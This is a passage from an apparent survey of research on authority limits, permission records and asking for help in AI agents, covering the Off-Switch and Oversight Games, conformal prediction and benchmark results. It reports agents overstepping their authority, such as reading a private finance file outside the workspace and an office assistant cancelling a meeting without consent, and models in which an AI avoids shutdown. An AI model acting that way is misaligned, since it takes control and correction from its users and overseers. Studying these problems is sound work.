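The second and fourth rows show that asking can be admissible when acting is not. The agent needs authority before it deletes anything, but requesting that authority changes nothing outside the conversation. A question can still fail the tests, for example if asking it would reveal a user's medical appointment to a colleague.

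Doing nothing always passes the permission test, but it can fail the severe-loss test. For example, an agent that monitors a server may notice an attack that will cause severe loss unless someone intervenes. Tang and colleagues treat compulsory escalation as a separate case because staying silent is then not a real option. Developers have to plan for such cases, since the two tests could otherwise rule out every action available to the agent.

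Only admissible actions compete on utility, which for a single step is

r = task benefit + β × long-term benefit − λ_I × interruption − λ_Q × questioning − λ_E × faulty execution − λ_P × loss of privacy

The weights β and λ convert these quantities into a common unit. The formula has no term for lack of authority, because unauthorised actions never reach this stage. The whole problem is then to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

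subject to E[Σ γᵗ cⱼ,ₜ] ≤ Bⱼ for each type of cost j, and an admissible action at every step

Here cⱼ,ₜ is the cost of type j at step t, and Bⱼ is its budget. The budgets are softer limits because they hold only on average, and each has a multiplier that weighs going over it against the objective. The last condition has no multiplier and must hold at every step with probability 1.

If the same measure of questioning appears in both the utility and a budget, its total penalty is therefore λ_Q plus the budget's multiplier. If λ_Q is 1 minute and the multiplier is 3 minutes, the agent should ask only questions worth more than 4 minutes.

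The record also enters the value of a question:

value = Σ P(y) × V(belief and record after answer y) − V(belief and record now) − question cost

Suppose that permanently deleting an old archive would save the user 10 minutes, the agent is 99% sure the user would say yes, and asking takes 1 minute. Without permission, the agent can only leave the archive alone, which saves 0 minutes. Asking therefore saves an expected 0.99 × 10 − 0 − 1 = 8.9 minutes. If the deletion would save only 1 minute, asking would lose an expected 0.01 minutes, so the agent should leave the archive alone without asking. A strict limit on authority therefore does not require the agent to ask about every unauthorised action.

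Tang and colleagues offer the formulation as a language for analysing agents and did not build or test an agent that uses it, so the case for it rests on an argument about what prices can and cannot achieve.

### What a penalty would permit

Suppose a developer leaves unauthorised actions available but subtracts a penalty F for each one. Let G be the expected gain from such an action over the best authorised alternative. The agent will exceed its authority whenever G is greater than F. A gain larger than F is always conceivable, so the penalty only sets how much the agent must expect to gain before it overrules the user. Someone who tells an agent not to sell their shares does not usually mean that it may sell them if the profit exceeds a figure the developer chose.

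A penalty that applies only when the user objects is weaker still. If q is the probability that the user would have agreed, the expected penalty is (1 − q) × F. For an agent that assigns a 99% probability to a "yes", that is only 1% of F. The penalty therefore deters the agent least when it is most confident that the user would agree, whether or not that confidence is justified.

Suppose an agent has authority to search for flights but not to buy them. At 5 p.m. it finds a fare that will rise by $300 at 6 p.m., and the user is on a plane without internet access. The agent is 99% sure that the user would tell it to buy. If it is wrong, the user loses $500 on a non-refundable ticket. Buying therefore has an expected gain of 0.99 × 300 − 0.01 × 500 = $292.

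| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Penalty of $200 for any unauthorised purchase | Buys, because 292 exceeds 200 |
| Penalty of $1,000 for any unauthorised purchase | Waits, but would buy if the fare were about to rise by $1,100 |
| Penalty of $1,000 only if the user would have refused | Buys, because the expected penalty is $10 |
| Unauthorised purchases are inadmissible | Waits, however large the saving |

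If 100 users were in this position and the agent's estimate was correct, the limit would make 99 of them pay $300 more than necessary and save one from wasting $500, for a net loss of $29,200. Even if the agent were overconfident, buying would still save money on average as long as more than 62.5% of users would agree.

The case for the limit in this example is that it gives the user control. A user who knows that the agent cannot buy without permission can give it access to a payment card without trusting its estimates of their wishes. Under the other rules, the agent's use of the card depends on probabilities and gains that the user never sees. Over 1,000 purchases at 99% confidence, the agent would spend about ten users' money against their wishes, without giving them a chance to stop it.

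The agent can also avoid much of this cost. It can try another channel, prepare the booking so that the user can approve it on landing, or place a free hold if the record allows that. Better, it can ask at noon, "If a fare under $600 is about to expire and I can't reach you, may I buy it?" The record can store a conditional permission like any other. Asking at noon is worth 0.99 × $300 = $297 to an agent that cannot buy without permission. An agent that pays a $1,000 penalty only for purchases the user would have refused gains just $15 by asking, so it has much less reason to ask in time.

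Emergencies are a harder case. If a pipe bursts while the user is unreachable, nearly anyone would want the agent to call a plumber, and waiting may cost thousands of dollars. Users can grant emergency authority in advance, such as permission to spend up to $500 to prevent damage. In an emergency nobody foresaw, the permission requirement will sometimes produce a worse result than acting on a good guess would.

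### Vague permissions, extra prompts and very large penalties

People seldom state permissions precisely, which makes it hard to say what a record should contain. In one of the test runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a user had told the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator considered the additions unauthorised, but the AI judge did not. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both assessed, although they were checking for specific forbidden actions, which is easier than defining the whole scope of an instruction.

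Vague instructions are as much a problem for a penalty as for a limit, because a grader has to interpret the instruction before it can penalise an action as unauthorised. Tang and colleagues limit the damage from misreadings by separating permission into tiers for reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to other people and irreversible commitments. A developer could let the agent rely on a plausible reading of an instruction for the lower tiers and require explicit consent for the higher ones.

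Strict limits may produce more prompts, and people may scrutinize each one less and less before approving it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Broader permissions reduce the number of prompts by letting a user approve a group of related actions, for example, or any purchase below a certain amount. They also give the agent more room to act against the user's wishes, but the user decides how broad the permissions are.

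A very large penalty is the strongest alternative to a limit. If no unauthorised action could gain more than $10,000, a penalty of $10,001 per action would deter a perfectly calculating agent as well as a ban would. The Oversight Game, a formal model of an agent and its supervisor, includes penalty thresholds of this kind. But the developer has to know the largest possible gain in advance. An infinite penalty would avoid this problem, but it would be equivalent to a ban. A finite penalty also has to apply every time. If training detects only one unauthorised action in 50, a penalty of $10,001 has an expected value of about $200. A penalty also works only through what the agent has learned, whereas software outside the agent can block a purchase even if the agent has learned badly.

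### Friday, an assistant with user-set rules

Electric Elves, an early office assistant, used both large penalties and strict limits. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used the system heavily from June to December 2000. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations.

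The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to act alone and when to hand over a decision. If it handed over a decision and the user did not reply, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One user's Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user had not replied in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

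These failures happened under a real deadline with an unreachable user, and they show the danger of treating silence as a transfer of authority. After five minutes of silence, the agent had no new information, but it could now cancel the meeting.

The second version planned several steps ahead with a Markov decision process. It could ask the user, wait, and postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to give the user more time to answer. It asked before cancelling a meeting because wrongly cancelling one carried a large penalty. An infinite penalty kept it from delaying the same meeting a fourth time. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the first. This supports the objection that a large penalty can be enough, at least for a calendar assistant whose designers can list most of the possible harms.

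Users still wanted rules of their own, because they knew things about themselves that the designers did not. Some banned Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. One rule forced Friday to hand over control five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other participants whether its user would attend. Users could forbid or require particular situations and actions, and the planner treated these rules as limits on probability:

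forbidden: P(the agent ever reaches situation s and takes action a) = 0

required: P(the agent eventually reaches situation s and takes action a) = 1

The planner also worked backwards from each rule. If the rules forbade every action in some situation, the planner forbade that situation and any earlier action that might lead to it. An agent with a permission record needs to look ahead in a similar way. Otherwise, it might cancel a user's old flight before finding out whether it may buy the new one.

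Scerri and colleagues combined ten rules from all the users and applied them to the meeting planner. The rules removed 1,180 of its 2,760 possible situations and cut the average number of available actions in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. Planning took 28% less time. The rules still left most decisions to the planner, so the system relied on both limits and prices. The researchers did not compare Friday's mistakes with and without user-set rules. Even when a rule forces an agent to hand over a decision, the person may not answer.

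### Approval for one exact action

Friday's rules changed only when a user edited them, but in many tasks the facts change after the user has agreed. *Authorization Closure Graph* describes a permission record for such tasks. Suppose a customer sets a limit of $100 for a flight and the agent finds one for $80, but the price rises to $120 before the agent books it. The earlier approval no longer covers the purchase, but the customer's choice of date and destination still applies.

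The record is a graph with three kinds of entry: permissions from the user, facts from trusted sources such as the airline's database, and consequences calculated from them, such as the amount to pay. Links show which entries depend on which others, and every entry has a version number. A consequence has authority only if it is based on the current versions of the entries it depends on and meets one of three conditions, which the developer assigns in advance:

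| Type of consequence | Condition for authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The permissions it depends on are in force | A booking detail that follows from the approved flight |
| Bounded | Those permissions are in force and the value is within the user's limit | An $80 fare under a $100 limit |
| Confirmed | The user has approved this consequence in its current version | Losing $152 by spending a non-refundable $500 certificate on a $348 fare |

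A confirmation covers the exact action displayed and the consequences shown with it. If a price, a date or another relevant fact changes, the approval no longer applies. A casual "yes" authorizes nothing if the system cannot connect it to a displayed action. Just before the action runs, the software checks the version numbers again and uses up one of the approved executions, so the agent cannot make the same payment twice on one approval.

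The software then blocks the action if it breaks a business rule, which a customer cannot waive. If only authority or evidence is missing, it requests the smallest set of items from which the rest follow. Otherwise, it authorises the action. In the example, it looks up the new fare itself and asks the customer only whether to raise the limit to $120. If a second passenger is on the same booking, that passenger's approvals remain valid. The paper proves that this smallest set is unique, but not that requesting it leads to the shortest conversation, since each answer may reveal something else that needs approval.

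The researchers tested the system with three language models on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks, or 492 runs. Models that had only written instructions made at least one unsafe change in 75 runs, compared with 8 runs with the graph. The graph also raised or preserved task success in five of the six combinations of model and industry. When the system accepted approval of an action without separate approval of its calculated consequences, airline runs with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18.

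A second test addressed the worry about extra prompts. The researchers took actions that an agent had proposed, changed a permission or a fact, and compared ways of handling the earlier approvals. They limited how many missing items the user would supply:

| After a change, the system... | Safely completed with up to 4 items | Safely completed with up to 16 items |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the old approval | 25% | 25% |
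| Discards everything and starts again | 25% | 75% |
| Discards only what the change affects and requests the smallest set | 91.7% | 100% |

Strict limits therefore don't have to produce many prompts if the system keeps track of what is still valid. This second test used scripted answers and cases designed to include such changes, so it does not show how often the changes matter in practice. The graph also depends on developers correctly listing every tool's consequences, which is much easier for an airline agent than for a general office agent.

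### How often agents exceed their authority

A record of this kind would be unnecessary if agents reliably stayed within their instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do with AuthorizationBench, released in October 2026. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. The agent can complete every task without those actions, but nothing prevents it from taking them. If the agent asks, a simulated user answers and refuses anything on the list.

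The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks. The agent took at least one unauthorised action in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. In one run, a user asked for a sales target from the agent's workspace. The agent searched the home directory, outside the workspace, and read a private finance file.

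Every task contained a temptation based on a known failure, and 118 of the 286 included a malicious message, so the 19.2% is not the failure rate for ordinary tasks. In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures, such as a convenient shortcut (23.5% of runs), than when a malicious message encouraged them to (17.6%).

Better task performance would not solve the problem either. Agents that completed the task took unauthorised actions in 19.1% of runs, almost the same as the overall rate. More reasoning made no significant difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

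In 91 further pairs of tasks, the unauthorised action caused direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents took it in 17.9% of runs of the harmful version and 20.8% of runs of the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across the whole benchmark, 36.6% of the runs with unauthorised actions came from tasks where those actions caused no direct harm. A reward that subtracts only measurable losses would not have penalised the actions in those runs.

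Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This may be because asking helps, or because careful agents both ask more and overstep less. Many questions also came too late. In 68% of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an unauthorised action, the agent asked only after the first such action. A system that checks the permission record before every action would not have this problem, provided it recognised the action as unauthorised.

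### Rules that users write themselves

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people without a software background would protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The study analysed 113 participants who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

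The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
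|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unnecessary actions approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unnecessary actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-reviewed group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time when Yan included the time people spent setting them.

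The main reason is that participants seldom used the rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically. Even for private data, where every proposed action was unnecessary, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

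In Tang and colleagues' terms, those 133 actions were authorised, because the user had said "yes" to each. The limit worked as designed, but it protected people only when they refused. Some of the approvals may have been sensible. In this group, 31 participants saw a prompt to call the airport and confirm the flight, and all of them approved it. Many people might want that call even though they had not requested it. The study can't separate real wishes from careless approvals, since participants had no money or data at stake.

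It also does not explain why the group with rules approved more. Participants who had chosen "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the remaining decisions were more permissive. But this cannot account for the lower blocking rate, because that rate includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. The number of prompts alone cannot account for it either, because this group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved every action.

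Rules written in plain language also need software to determine which tools they cover. Yan built a classifier to do this and tested it separately, because the participants' sessions used fixed categories. In simulations of "never" rules, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%.

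Yan suggests that the interface could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow those messages and still be prompted about new recipients. The interface would use its prediction to help draft the permission, and the user's confirmation would record it. Yan did not test this design.

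## What can be guaranteed with few questions

A permission record makes an agent ask even when asking does not serve its goal. Other researchers have looked for conditions under which an agent pursuing its goal will choose to ask without being required to, or a rule for asking will keep errors below a stated level. Most of their results are theorems, so their practical value depends on how well the assumptions fit real agents and users.

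### Why uncertainty gives an agent reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to serve a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can bypass its off switch and act at once, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows what the action is worth to them, and being off is worth 0.

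Suppose an office agent is deciding whether to delete a folder of old files. It estimates a 90% chance that the deletion saves the user 10 minutes and a 10% chance that it wastes 50.

| Choice | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Propose the deletion and wait | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |

Waiting is worth 5 minutes more than deleting at once, because the user blocks the deletion exactly when it would do harm. This difference equals p × L from the one-step rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the best alternative, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. As in value-of-information arguments, a free and accurate answer cannot make the decision worse.

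The theorem ignores the burden of asking. If asking takes even a minute, an agent that is confident enough no longer has this reason to defer, even if its confidence is unjustified. This incentive therefore cannot replace a hard requirement to get permission.

Human mistakes weaken it too. If the user gives the wrong reply with probability q, waiting is worth 9 − 14q minutes, which beats deleting at once as long as q is below 36%. For an agent that is 99% sure the deletion would help, q has to be below about 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows an action of value U with probability

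1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10 minutes, this person allows the helpful deletion 73% of the time and the harmful one only 0.7% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.5 minutes, still more than the 4 from deleting at once.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

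σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of the human's judgement. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The second term outweighs the first in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

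Making the agent as uncertain as possible does not fix this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty reduces its value more sharply when it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the human's reply. A robot that could learn them another way might disable the off switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide for itself.

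Later models relax other assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the AI know different things, and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder and has checked that it has a backup, but the user cannot see this and would refuse. Asking then prevents a deletion that the user would want if they knew about the backup. Telling the user would solve the problem here, but Garber and colleagues show that adding a limited communication channel can make the AI defer less in some games. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a human who reasons imperfectly, and proves that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

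### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the problem from one decision to a whole task and includes a penalty for asking. An existing agent with a fixed policy proposes an action at each step. A small added policy determines whether the agent carries out the action or asks the human. At the same time, the human decides whether to trust the agent or check its work. If the agent asks and the human checks, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. In every other case, the proposed action goes ahead, so the human cannot stop an agent that does not ask. The model covers cooperative agents, which may make mistakes but do not try to evade oversight.

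In the main version, the agent and the human receive the same reward at each step:

reward = −λ × (1 if an unsafe action goes ahead) − c_ask × (1 if the agent asks) − c_check × (1 if the human checks)

This resembles the Lagrangian for minimising questions under a safety limit, with a fixed multiplier λ. It does not include the original task's reward, so the developer does not need to know that reward but does need a list of unsafe actions for every situation. In the paper's first experiment, λ is 50 and the penalties for asking and checking are 0.1 each, so doing both is worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action exceeds (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 50 = 0.4%.

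The benefit arises only if both sides do their part. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, the shared reward is:

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The outcome where the agent acts and the human trusts is also stable, because asking only adds a penalty if the human never checks, and so does checking if the agent never asks. Overman and Bayati rely on a proof that two players who each improve their own policy will settle on a stable outcome, which may not be the best one. When harm is certain, the agent gains from asking as long as the human checks more than 0.2% of the time. If the chance of harm is only 1%, the expected loss is 0.5, and the human has to check more than 20% of the time for the agent to gain from asking.

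### When more autonomy cannot hurt the human

Under the alignment theorem, if an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot make the human worse off. The proof needs two conditions.

The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that a single function Φ captures what either side gains by changing its own policy. Each side's total expected reward then splits into two parts:

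agent's value = Φ(both policies) + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = Φ(both policies) + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

When the agent stops asking, its own extra term stays the same, so any gain to the agent equals the rise in Φ. The human receives the same rise in Φ, plus any change in the human's extra term. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's extra term does not fall when the agent stops asking, which means that being asked never benefits the human in itself.

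If both sides share one reward, the extra terms are zero and both conditions hold, but the theorem then reduces to the tautology that a change which raises the shared reward raises it. The theorem is more informative when the rewards differ, but the assumption is then easier to doubt. A manager may want an assistant to ask before emailing a client, even if the manager always agrees, because the question keeps them informed and leaves a record of who approved the message. Suppose the agent saves one minute by not asking, so Φ rises by 1, but the manager values being consulted as much as saving three minutes. The agent then gains 1 while the manager loses 2. A developer could add the value of consultation to the shared reward, but would first have to know that the manager values it and by how much.

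Overman and Bayati give one example with separate rewards in which the assumption holds. In it, the human can only trust the agent or shut it down, each question lowers the human's reward, and the human values the outcome of the proposed action at least as much as the agent does. This last requirement excludes many of the cases where people most need protection, such as an action worth 10 to the agent and −20 to the human.

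### The least oversight that keeps the agent safe

Another theorem addresses the constrained problem directly. If at least one pair of policies never allows an unsafe action, then one of the safe pairs has the lowest expected cost of asking and checking among the safe pairs. With that pair, neither side can lower the cost by changing only its own policy without giving up safety.

Most of this follows from the definitions, since the method chooses the safe pair of policies that requires the least oversight. But it relies on two assumptions that are difficult to meet. First, the developer must know which actions are unsafe in each situation. A developer can list permanently deleting files as unsafe, but whether a flight booking is wrong depends on what the traveller wants, which is often the reason for asking. Second, a safe pair of policies must exist, so the human must always be able to find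 a safe alternative and must check every time one is needed. Even then, a lot of oversight may be necessary if the existing agent often proposes unsafe actions.

The theorem treats safety as a hard limit. Overman and Bayati also derive a finite penalty that should have the same effect, if every unsafe pair of policies has at least some minimum probability η of doing harm:

λ > (c_ask + c_check) ÷ ((1 − γ) × η)

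With both costs at 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the threshold is 20 ÷ η. A penalty of 50 is enough only if every unsafe pair does harm in more than 40% of runs, and ruling out a pair that does harm in 1% of runs requires a penalty above 2,000. Even that is too low when the harm comes late, because the proof uses the full penalty, while the discount factor shrinks penalties that come later.

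The performance theorem limits how much the original task can suffer. It assumes that each correction by the human reduces expected future reward by at most ε. If the human corrected every step, the total loss would be at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε ÷ (1 − γ)

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10, equal to the reward for reaching the goal in the paper's first experiment. An agent could therefore lose that much and still satisfy the bound. The bound is loose because it allows for a correction at every step. By the same reasoning, five corrections can lose at most 0.5, so a cap on interventions would also limit the loss in performance, provided each correction is nearly as good as the action it replaces.

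### Tests of the Oversight Game

The first experiment used a gridworld, a simulated map of 10 by 12 squares. The existing agent had learned an efficient route along dirt paths, and Overman and Bayati placed lava across it in three places. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random move that avoided the lava.

At the start of training, the two players intervened at about 50% of steps and the violation rate was about 15%. Within 2,500 rounds, violations fell to zero, and interventions settled at 28.2% of steps. The intervention rate stayed that high partly because a random correction can send the agent somewhere from which it soon has to ask again. The players also trained on the same map used for the test and learned about the lava partly by entering it, which would not be acceptable if the harm were real.

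In a variation, the penalty for asking applied only to the agent, and the penalty for checking, ten times as large, applied only to the human. The agent asked at about 40% of steps, the human checked at about 32%, and violations again fell to zero. The theorem for slightly different rewards guarantees much less. If private penalties can reach 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, it allows a change that benefits the agent to lower the human's total reward by up to 200, four times the penalty for entering lava.

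For the second experiment, the researchers converted 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents with tools, into short sequences of decisions. They trained on 114 and held out 30 for testing. In one scenario, a user hosting a party that starts at 8 p.m. asks the agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email. The agent might misidentify the guests, and the user has not said when their access should end. Asking only at those two points earns an expected reward of about 21, compared with −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking.

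Two separately trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the "human". Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, while the model playing the human learned to check in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones. In a task with two risky states and eight safe ones, the agent would ask about 2.3 questions on average, compared with ten if it asked in every state.

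The test made it easy to recognise when to ask. The description of the second risky state in the party scenario included the fact that the user had given no end time, whereas the agents in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had to discover such gaps themselves. Asking was also clearly the better choice in every risky state, because asking and checking together carried a penalty of 6, while acting alone had at least a 70% chance of a penalty of at least 18, an expected loss of at least 12.6. Before training, the agent already asked in about 85% of risky states and 40–50% of safe ones, so much of what it learned was when not to ask. The "human" was always available, and its checks always led to a safe result. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate with the right reward, but it provides no evidence about how people would behave.

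### Conformal prediction

The Oversight Game needs a list of unsafe actions, whereas conformal prediction, a statistical method, needs only example tasks with their correct answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. The developer chooses a target success rate, and the method determines how sure the robot has to be before it acts without asking for help.

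The model first lists several possible next steps and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer then runs it on N calibration tasks and notes its confidence in the correct option each time. Suppose that nine tasks give these values, from highest to lowest:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10

For a target of 1 − ε, the threshold is the value in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. A target of 80% gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.35. On a new task, the robot shortlists every option with a confidence of at least 0.35. If the shortlist has exactly one option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

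The method works because a tenth task of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The correct option misses the shortlist only if the new task ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. This argument does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. A target of 90% moves the threshold to the ninth value, 0.10, and the robot asks more:

| Instruction | Confidence in each option | Target of 80% | Target of 90% |
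|---|---|---|---|
| Place the bowl in the microwave | Plastic bowl 0.48, metal bowl 0.41, something else 0.11 | Asks about the two bowls | Asks about all three options |
| Throw away the apple core | Compost 0.80, landfill 0.15, recycling 0.05 | Uses the compost bin | Asks whether to use compost or landfill |
| Throw away the can | Recycling 0.97, landfill 0.02, compost 0.01 | Uses the recycling bin | Uses the recycling bin |

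The bowl example comes from the paper, where only the plastic bowl is safe to heat. The numbers are illustrative.

Ren and colleagues describe their aim as reaching the target with minimal help, which is close to minimising questions under a quality floor. But their method minimises the average length of the shortlist, and only if the model's confidence is accurate. Two shortlists of two options each have the same average length as a shortlist of one and a shortlist of three, but the first pair leads to two questions and the second to only one. The paper leaves minimising the number of questions to future work.

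For a task with several steps, the method uses the model's lowest confidence in a correct step as the value for the whole task, so confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a value of 0.5. Applying the resulting threshold at every step gives a guarantee for the whole task. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%, the plan was right in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method that added options until their combined confidence reached a set level asked at 72% of steps and in every trial.

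In an office kitchen, the robot asked for help on 67% of tasks, compared with 81% for the simpler method. When GPT-3.5, a poorer planner in this setting, replaced the original language model, the plans' success rate stayed above the 85% target, but the robot needed help on 86% of tasks. The method guarantees a success rate, but the number of questions needed to reach it depends on how good the model is.

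### When the conformal guarantee holds

For the guarantee to hold, new tasks have to resemble the calibration tasks. Suppose the shortlist contains the correct option for 95% of clear instructions and 55% of vague ones. If a quarter of the calibration tasks were vague, the overall rate during calibration is 85%. If half the instructions are vague once the agent is in use, the rate drops to 75%.

The developer also needs enough calibration tasks. The 80% in the example is an average over all the sets of nine tasks the developer might have drawn. In about 20% of those sets, the true rate is below 70%. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labelling the tasks took an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

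The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly. If the kitchen robot received a wrong answer to 10% of its questions, its success rate could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. The robot also has to perceive its surroundings correctly and carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Finally, the guarantee counts every failure equally, so like any cap on the error rate it needs a separate safety limit beside it.

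### Later conformal methods

Some extensions aim to reduce the number of questions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into logical formulas for robots, consults a second language model when the first one's shortlist has more than one option. It keeps only the options on both shortlists and asks a person if more than one remains. This reduces reliability, because if each shortlist omits the correct option 5% of the time, the combined list may omit it up to 10% of the time. Each shortlist therefore needs a stricter target.

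*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of household robots. In simulation, the teams completed 94.6% of missions when the target was 90%, and 96.6% when it was 95%. With a smaller language model, raising the target from 90% to 95% increased the share of decisions needing help from 8.9% to 15.6%.

Other extensions limit harm rather than the number of errors. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety check to an agent that operates a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, such as tapping a payment button, and the agent carries out actions that score below a threshold. For the rest, a second model chooses whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abandon the action, so a risky action doesn't always lead to a question.

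The threshold is the highest one for which

(harmful calibration actions that the agent would carry out + 1) ÷ (calibration actions + 1) ≤ harm budget

With 999 calibration actions and a harm budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions. With fewer than 99 calibration actions, no threshold can meet a 1% budget, because the 1 added to the count of harmful actions is already more than 1% of the total.

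In Feng and colleagues' formula, a 1% budget limits harmful autonomous actions to 1% of all the agent's proposals, including those the check stops. This is a weaker guarantee than the one they describe, that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. If the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5% of the actions it takes could be harmful. *CRC-Router* (2026), which decides whether a medical AI's findings need human review, limits the same kind of quantity, the probability that the system both accepts a finding and is wrong about it.

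Phone agents also encounter apps and layouts that were rare in the calibration data. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to the kinds of examples that are more common in use than in calibration. If a banking app accounts for 2% of the calibration data and 10% of actual use, each banking example counts five times. This corrects for differences in how often known apps appear, but not for apps missing from the calibration data.

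The agent's own decisions can also change the situations it meets. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and calculates how far a new policy may depart from it. It can correct for the effect of switching policies because the developer knows how likely each policy is to choose each action. The guarantee still assumes that the mix of situations the agent doesn't influence stays the same.

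### When questions can become rare

Conformal methods set a threshold before the agent starts, and the agent may keep asking at the same rate forever. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study whether an agent can learn from the answers and ask less often over time, without ever making an irreparable mistake.

In this model, the agent faces a series of T situations. In each, it can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action the agent takes has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is its chance of getting through the whole series without one. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. The aim is for its chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

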